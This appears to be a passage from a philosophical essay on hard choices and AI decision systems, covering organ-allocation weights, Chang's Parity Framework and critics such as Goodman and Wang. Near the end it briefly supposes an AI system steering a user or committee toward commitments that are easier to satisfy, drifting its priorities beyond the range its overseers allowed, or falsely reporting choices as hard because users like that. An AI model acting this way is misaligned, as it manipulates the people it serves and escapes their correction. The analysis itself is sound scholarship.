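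The second ranking is hard to accept because it implies that no number of good lives can make up for the loss of a single point of quality. A defender can say that different permissible rankings draw this line at different points in the spectrum, so no one step is special, but each ranking still has to draw it somewhere. People who find the Repugnant Conclusion hard enough to believe may accept this implication. However, the ordinary small-improvement argument doesn't support it, because a large improvement would close the gaps in that argument's rankings.

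The liver score with a fixed λ allows no persistent gaps. If λ is 0.01, then 700 extra miles cancel out 7 points of urgency, and more miles outweigh them. Someone who thought that no saving in transport could justify an additional death would reject the score without believing in a gap, because she would rank lives above transport. There would be a persistent gap only if her view and the view that enough savings can justify a death were both permissible.

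### Could a better judge find the best option?

The case for gaps in these decisions is weaker if people just don't know which option is best. Some of the disagreement about organ allocation is about facts. Papalexopoulos and colleagues estimated that the new lung policy would prevent 62 deaths a year on the waiting list, while a separate simulation by the national transplant registry gave 87. A better model could narrow that difference, and it might show that one policy saves so many more lives that the weights hardly matter.

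Better facts wouldn't reveal λ, the number of points of urgency a mile is worth. If there is a correct λ that nobody knows, a wiser judge, conceivably an AI system, might be able to find it. People would then need some way to tell that the system had found it. They could check a fact they had missed if the system pointed it out, but they would have no way to check a bare report that a mile is worth 0.013 points of urgency. A confident answer wouldn't be evidence that the system had found λ either, because a system that gives every option a single score always has an answer.

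If the difficulty is due to vagueness, policymakers can remove it by choosing a more precise meaning. Federal rules require the network to seek the "best use" of donated organs and to distribute them equitably, but neither requirement is precise enough to determine a set of weights. The board's vote could be understood as making "best use" more precise, after which one patient comes first for each lung. But the people who wrote to object seemed to think the board had made a mistake, not just chosen one acceptable meaning over another. This is some evidence against vagueness, although their predictions about deaths might explain most of their objection.

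### Telling a gap from a question that is too hard for raters

Suppose two AI systems have each written a long program to control a ventilator, and raters are asked which program is safer. The raters may be unable to say because they can't follow the code. If thorough testing showed that one program fails ten times as often as the other, they would rank them immediately. Their hesitation came from the limits of human assessment, not from a gap in the value ranking.

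The two checks suggested earlier for raters' labels also apply here. One is whether the hesitation remains once raters have full information, and the other is whether it remains after one option is slightly improved. The information has to come first, because raters who can't follow the code will also be unsure whether a slightly improved version of one program is safer than the other.

A more informative test would measure how large an improvement must be to settle the choice, and how that amount changes as raters learn more. In the hospital example, suppose the manager can estimate programme A's score for life-years only to within a certain margin. The table shows how far her initial estimate of 8 would have to rise for her to be sure that A is better than B.

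| Margin of error | Improvement needed, if weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are permissible | Improvement needed, if only equal weights are permissible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | More than 3 points | More than 1 point |
| Half a point | More than 2.5 points | More than half a point |
| None | More than 2 points | Any improvement |

As her information gets better, the improvement needed shrinks to zero if the programmes are really tied, but levels off at 2 points if there is a gap. Experimenters could run the same test on liver policies by showing people the simulated outcomes in increasing detail and asking at each stage how many fewer deaths one policy would need before they preferred it.

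Levelling off would rule out a tie and missing facts about the options, but it wouldn't prove that there is a gap. The manager would need the same improvement if there were one correct but unknown weight between 0.4 and 0.6, or if "better overall" were vague within that range. Further reflection might help to separate these explanations. If well-informed people who think for longer, without consulting one another, tend to settle on the same weight, that suggests one weight is correct. If they settle on different weights and regard each other's as reasonable, incommensurability or vagueness is more likely.

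The test is hardest to apply to work that no human can check, which is where people would most like to use it. Raters must then rely on summaries, possibly written by another AI system. A summary could make a hard choice look easy by leaving out a criterion, or make an easy choice look hard by exaggerating a minor drawback. Before relying on raters' hesitation, experimenters could try the same kind of summary on pairs where they already know that one option is better.

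## What an AI system should do when neither option is better

Suppose testing suggests there really is a gap between programmes A and B, and the hospital has left the choice to an AI system. The system could hand the choice back to the manager, pick at random, follow a rule fixed in advance, or revise its own priorities until one programme ranks higher. Under the rule of maximization it may fund either programme, so none of these policies would give a wrong answer in this one case. They differ in who makes the decision, how it affects later choices and who is accountable for it.

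### Creating reasons by committing

The case for handing the choice to a person is strongest if people can do something in a hard choice that a machine can't. Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, argues that they can. She imagines a woman choosing whether to spend her life with Tom, Dick or Harry, who are on a par. The woman can *commit* to Harry by putting herself behind some feature of a life with him. Her commitment gives that feature value it didn't have before, so Harry may now be best for her. It also changes her later reasons, since nights out with other men lose some of their appeal.

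Chang calls the reasons that a commitment creates *will-based*, in contrast to *given* reasons, which don't depend on the chooser's will. A person can also *drift* into a life with Harry, choosing him for his good qualities without standing behind the choice. Harry then stays on a par with the others.

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, doubt that this power belongs especially to hard choices. People can promise to do what they already had enough reason to do, and a committee's vote can bind it even when one option was clearly better. They add that new reasons can produce new hard choices, for example when someone can't keep both of two promises and neither is weightier.

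Commitment also matters to whether a machine may toss a coin. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that a coin toss is never *intrinsically* permissible in a hard choice, meaning that how the options compare never permits it, though there may be an outside reason to toss one, such as being in a hurry. She thinks a coin toss is always intrinsically permissible if the options are incomparable or the difficulty is due to uncertainty or vagueness.

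Her examples include prison sentences and foster care, where a coin toss does seem wrong. But judges have a duty not to decide arbitrarily, which Chang herself counts as an outside reason. That duty would forbid a coin toss even between two exactly equal sentences. Wang sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily when there is no such duty, as in the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, and it is hard to say what the traveller would be doing wrong.

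### A design that asks people to commit

Chang proposes a way of building AI systems around hard choices, called the Parity Framework. (The Parity Model is the specific decision procedure that goes with it.)

The framework starts from data about values. Chang thinks current systems go wrong by pursuing measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Amazon's software for finding the best job applicants looked for people who resembled past successful employees, most of whom were men, and it marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess club. Another program looked for the sickest patients by predicting their medical costs. It missed more than half of the Black patients it should have found, because they tended to receive less care unless they were much sicker.

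Chang would instead give the system judgments such as "Arun is a productive worker", made by people in a position to know. Laitinen and Sahlgren also think machines need evaluative data, because value doesn't rise in proportion to quantity. A tenth car is worth much less to its owner than the first. But a manager who favours men may also judge them more productive, so Chang's approach still depends on whose judgments the system receives.

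The framework also uses many small algorithms, each for choices in which the same values matter. For example, one might rank candidates for factory jobs, while another might rank candidates for university posts.

The system has four possible answers: choose the first option, choose the second, toss a coin because they are equal, or report a hard choice. In Chang's example, it reports that two job candidates, Arun and Bing, are on a par. Arun is more productive, and Bing is a more creative team member. If the hiring committee discusses them and commits to productivity on the firm's behalf, the system makes the smallest change to its weights that puts Arun ahead without altering any ranking it has already delivered. It then uses the new weights for later candidates. If the committee chooses Arun without making that commitment, the system records the choice but still treats the pair as a hard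 choice.

Chang insists that the commitment must actually happen. If the committee pretended to commit, the system would rank later candidates by a priority the firm doesn't have. Even a machine that could predict commitments perfectly would have to wait for people to make them, because she thinks it matters that people are in charge of their own values.

In the hospital example, later rankings depend on what counts as the smallest change to the permissible weights. Suppose the weights on life-years run from 0.4 to 0.6, and the manager commits to fair access when choosing between A and B. The system must now rank B above A, so every permissible weight must be below 0.5. It could drop the weights of 0.5 and above, or move the whole range down. The table shows how B, which scores 4 on life-years and 8 on fair access, then compares with versions of A that score 4 on fair access.

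| A's life-years score | Weights before | Range narrowed (0.4 to just under 0.5) | Range moved (0.3 to just under 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | Hard choice | B better | B better |
| 8 | Hard choice | B better | B better |
| 8.5 | Hard choice | Hard choice | Hard choice |
| 10.5 | A better | A better | Hard choice |

Narrowing the range looks safer than moving it, because narrowing settles some hard choices and creates none, while moving the range can make an easy choice hard. Chang's rule about earlier rankings would prevent this only if the system had already compared B with the 10.5 version of A. Her examples include an easy choice that becomes hard after an adjustment, so she seems to have something like moving the range in mind.

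With either method, the order in which cases arrive affects the results. Chang accepts this because people's values also develop through the choices they happen to face, but it is less acceptable for a public body. A patient who applies in June might lose to someone she would have tied with in May, only because a committee made a commitment about two other patients in between.

Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, funded by a UK government grant for AI safety, to build simplified versions of the system. The team is working on recruitment and on an app that would ask people about a personal choice, tell them whether it is hard, and invite them to commit. The announcement reports no results. Chang says that the logician Kit Fine is supplying the mathematics, which represents approximate differences in value between options. She admits that there are many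 practical difficulties.

### Goodman's limit on AI

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) draws a stronger conclusion from Chang's theory, that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. Machine learning needs an objective function, such as a reward model, that gives each outcome a single number. If some options are on a par, no such function fully describes what a person values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell hopes that machines can learn people's values from the choices people make. Goodman replies that part of what people value depends on reasons they create in choosing, so that part may not be settled beforehand.

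His main example is a company that wants hiring software to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Goodman cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three attractive conditions generally can't all hold at once. An example shows how two of them conflict. Suppose that 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants would do the job well, and that the software puts each applicant's chance of doing so at either 80% or 20%. For these predictions to be accurate for both sexes, two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women must get the higher figure. Among applicants who would do the job well, the average prediction is then 73% for men and 60% for women, so accurate predictions treat equally good applicants differently on average.

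Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one. Proving that two definitions are incompatible doesn't establish this, because one may still be better. If software were deciding whom to call for a medical test, for example, missing fewer sick women might clearly matter more than perfectly accurate percentages. To show parity, Goodman would need something like the small-improvement argument for each pair of definitions.

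Even if Goodman is right about fairness, people only have to choose its definition and can leave individual decisions to AI. He allows that once people have committed to a definition, they can build it into software, which may then assess thousands of applicants. But he also warns that there is no obvious way to tell in advance when hard choices will arise, so some may come up long after people have chosen the definition.

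Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that robots can't commit, since a robot has no will or personal authority with which to create reasons. They also doubt that people can commit on a robot's behalf. Designers could make a robot always favour B over A, but it might then have to choose between B and A+. The table above shows this problem, since the choice between B and the 8.5 version of A is still hard after the commitment. Laitinen and Sahlgren also question whether designers have the standing to commit for anyone else, and compare them to someone who builds a faulty voting machine, which pre-empts citizens' votes without being a vote. Users do have standing over their own affairs, but to make each hard choice themselves, they would have to control the robot as it worked. A delivery robot, for example, might have to stop and phone its owner.

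The claim that nobody can make such decisions in advance seems too strong. A patient can write down today which treatments she would refuse if she became unconscious, and doctors have reason to respect her wishes if that happens. Her instructions may not cover every case, but then someone only has to decide the cases they leave out.

They also argue that parity would make a robot's task much harder, because parity isn't transitive. Designers would need data on how each pair of items compares, just as they would need data on each pair of people to predict who loves whom. If a range of permissible weights explains the gaps in the ranking instead, the system needs only that range and each programme's scores to work out which pairs are incommensurable.

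### When asking takes too long

Wang's main practical objection to handing hard choices over to people is that many systems have to act quickly or often. Besides self-driving cars, this probably applies to automated trading, health care and war.

Counting every hard choice can overstate the problem. Ranking 1,000 job applicants involves comparing 499,500 pairs, and if one in ten were hard, a committee would face almost 50,000 discussions. With one job to fill, however, it needs to discuss only the few candidates whom no other candidate beats. Chang suggests that a system could skip hard cases that have little effect on the result. She adds that if a field is full of important hard cases, it may be unsuitable for AI.

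This assumes that people would deliberate over each case without AI, but often they wouldn't. There is no time for a committee to debate who should get each donated liver, and the transplant network ranked patients by fixed rules long before anyone proposed AI agents. In such fields, refusing to use AI just means using another rule to decide.

Wang also gives a reason to want AI systems that at least recognise hard choices. If Sartre's pupil had chosen between his mother and the Free French without difficulty, we would suspect something was wrong with him. We might similarly be reluctant to trust an AI system that never identifies a choice as hard. Wang calls this the *untrustworthiness problem*.

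The suspicion is reasonable in the pupil's case because choosing easily suggests that he doesn't care enough about his mother or his country. An easy choice is weaker evidence about software. A system could give both values appropriate weight and still pick quickly, and another could report that choices are hard just because its makers had found that users like such reports. The hospital would learn more by checking whether the system's choices respond properly when the benefits to patients change. Still, the manager has good reason to distrust a system that presents B as simply better, because that would mislead her.

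### What random picking costs

If nobody can answer in time, the system could pick at random. Laitinen and Sahlgren leave open that a robot might treat both options as good enough and toss a coin. A single toss between A and B does no harm, but a series of tosses can, even without the swaps that make a money pump.

Suppose a health service funds one programme in each of two regions, and the benefits add up.

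| Region | Programme favouring life-years | Programme favouring fair access |
|---|---|---|
| East | (8, 4) | (4, 7) |
| West | (7, 4) | (4, 8) |

Both choices are hard if weights on life-years from 0.4 to 0.6 are permissible. The programme favouring fair access is better in the East when the weight is below about 0.43, and in the West when it is below about 0.57. If the system tosses a coin for each region, there is a one in four chance that it will favour fair access in the East and life-years in the West, for a total of (11, 11). Each choice is permissible on its own, but the combination is dominated, because the opposite choices would have produced (12, 12), which is better on both criteria.

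Any system with a single fixed weight avoids this mistake, because no weight is both below 0.43 and above 0.57. Separate decisions by two managers can lead to it just as easily as coin flips can. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgment *noise*. Chang argues that when officials place similar children in different foster homes, some of the variation may reflect hard choices and not mistakes. But variation can be wasteful even when no single decision is mistaken, as it can be with the two managers.

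Chang's design would avoid the waste if commitments carried over from one region to the other and only narrowed the range of weights. If the manager in the East committed to fair access, the system would keep only weights below 0.43, which would settle the choice in the West the same way. The small algorithms could undo this advantage, because a government might use one for hospitals and another for road safety. A commitment made in one would then not carry over to the other, although both affect how many years people live and who benefits.

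Random picking has one advantage over a fixed weight in that it spreads the losses. In 1,000 close contests for a liver between patients who live near donors and patients who live far away, flipping a coin would give each group about 500 organs, while a fixed penalty for distance could give nearly all of them to the nearby patients. The network could instead draw one permissible penalty at random each year and use it for every patient that year. Its decisions would then be consistent within a year, and over time no group would lose every close contest.

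Wang thinks that tossing a coin partly releases an agent from responsibility, because the result doesn't come from anything the agent wanted or believed. But somebody still decided to use a coin and which options were close enough to leave to it. If a hospital tossed a coin between B and a version of A that was better than B at every permissible weight, the hospital would still be responsible for the result.

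### Rules, roles and the people behind them

A fixed rule makes it easier to identify who is responsible, at least if people know who wrote it. When the transplant network's board changed the weights for lungs, patients could see the new percentages and object to them. But perhaps nobody outside a car company knows which engineer decided how much room its cars leave for cyclists. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that where robots affect other people's lives, those people should perhaps also have a say. Goodman suspects that organisations avoid committing to a definition of fairness unless a law makes them, so the weights in their software may have no acknowledged author.

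In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Roel Dobbe, Thomas Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue, as Chang reports their view, that hard cases are vague and that communities should settle them democratically. She objects that if a case is only vague, a coin toss would settle it just as well, so the reasons for democracy must come from outside the comparison of the options. She thinks democratic deliberation makes more sense if the options are on a par.

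Reasons from outside the comparison can still be strong enough to justify consulting the people affected. People waiting for a liver have a claim to some influence over the rules that rank them, whether the choice of rules is vague, a case of parity or just very difficult to get right.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that AI systems should follow the standards appropriate to their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. It allows that a reward model, which gives a single score, may be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving mathematics homework, where people often know how to weigh one aim against another. For a general assistant, the standard would be an ideal of how a good assistant behaves, including when the user's preferences are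 incomplete.

Wang objects that the standards for a role can also conflict and leave options incommensurable. They can, but a standard can settle what the system should do without settling which option is better. Suppose the standard for an adviser is to explain how programmes A and B differ and let the manager choose. The adviser then knows what to do, although neither programme is better. Similarly, a judge may know that she must not decide a sentence by tossing a coin, even if she doesn't know which sentence is best.

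The objection has more force when the standards conflict. If the manager is short of time and says "just tell me which one", the adviser's duty to help her may conflict with its duty to leave the decision to her. A more detailed standard could settle that case, for example by requiring the adviser to name one programme and add that the other is equally defensible. Some roles require the system to choose. The software that ranks liver patients has to put someone first, and a standard for its role would have to include the weights that people disagree about.

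Narrow tasks don't guarantee easy choices either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give travel planning as an example of a task where people can weigh their aims, but Wang uses choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona as an example of a hard choice. Both may be right about different trips. It rarely matters much which travel option the system picks.

### Letting the system settle its own priorities

The remaining policy is for the system to think until it prefers one option, as Sartre's pupil might have done. Wang says that an agent *resolves* a hard choice only if it forms a preference it didn't have before by deliberating, and changes in the process. Tossing a coin or applying fixed weights doesn't count. Wang argues that AI agents face a *resolution problem*, which is that even if they could recognise hard choices, they couldn't resolve them, because they can't revise their objectives as people do.

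Wang accepts that inability as a fact, based on expert opinion. Some systems modify their own reward models, but only within learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes. Whether this rules out resolution depends on what counts as resolution. An agent built on a language model can compare A and B, write in its notes that this hospital should put fair access first, and consult the note in later choices. If it follows the note reliably, it has formed a preference it didn't have before, without learning any new facts about the programmes.

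It might also abandon the priority as soon as someone reworded the question, and Wang reports no experiment that tests this. An experimenter could let an agent deliberate about A and B, then present the choices in the East and the West in separate sessions and check whether it applied the same priority to both. Consistent answers wouldn't prove that the agent had deliberated as a person would. Goodman cites a study in which choosing changed even infants' preferences, and they presumably hadn't thought about what kind of people they wanted to be.

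Wang would probably reply that the agent is only predicting text, and that people set it up to keep notes. That may be a good reason to deny that the priority is the agent's own. It is less relevant to safety, because the priority an agent acts on affects the hospital's patients whether or not that priority is its own.

Wang recognises that if agents can revise their objectives, those objectives may drift away from ours. The revisions an agent makes to resolve a hard choice would need to be limited, but Wang thinks the limit may be difficult to set. With explicit weights, it is easy to set, because the agent can be allowed only to narrow its range of weights. Suppose instead that the agent starts with weights on life-years from 0.4 to 0.6 and moves the whole range down by 0.1 each time it settles a choice in favour of fair access. After three such choices, the range is 0.1 to 0.3, and the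 agent ranks B above the 10.5 version of A, which was better than B at every weight the hospital originally allowed. Narrowing the range could never produce this reversal. But a language model's priorities are not a short list of numbers, so nobody can simply check whether they have stayed inside the original range.

Keeping people in charge of the priorities doesn't remove the danger entirely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system whose goal depends on the user's instructions, and which tries to maximise its reward over all possible instructions, has an incentive to steer the user towards ones that are easier to satisfy. A system built to ask for commitments could have a similar incentive. For example, it might describe Arun and Bing in a way that encouraged the committee to commit to productivity, because productive candidates were easier to find.

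Wang leaves open whether to build agents that can resolve hard choices, but suggests one possible benefit. If some AI agents should be accountable for their choices, they can be accountable in hard cases only by resolving them, since a coin toss breaks the link between the agent and the result. Wang admits that most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable in this way. If they can't, the main advantage of an agent that resolves hard choices over one that tosses a coin is consistency, and the hospital could get that by having its own board adopt a set of weights.
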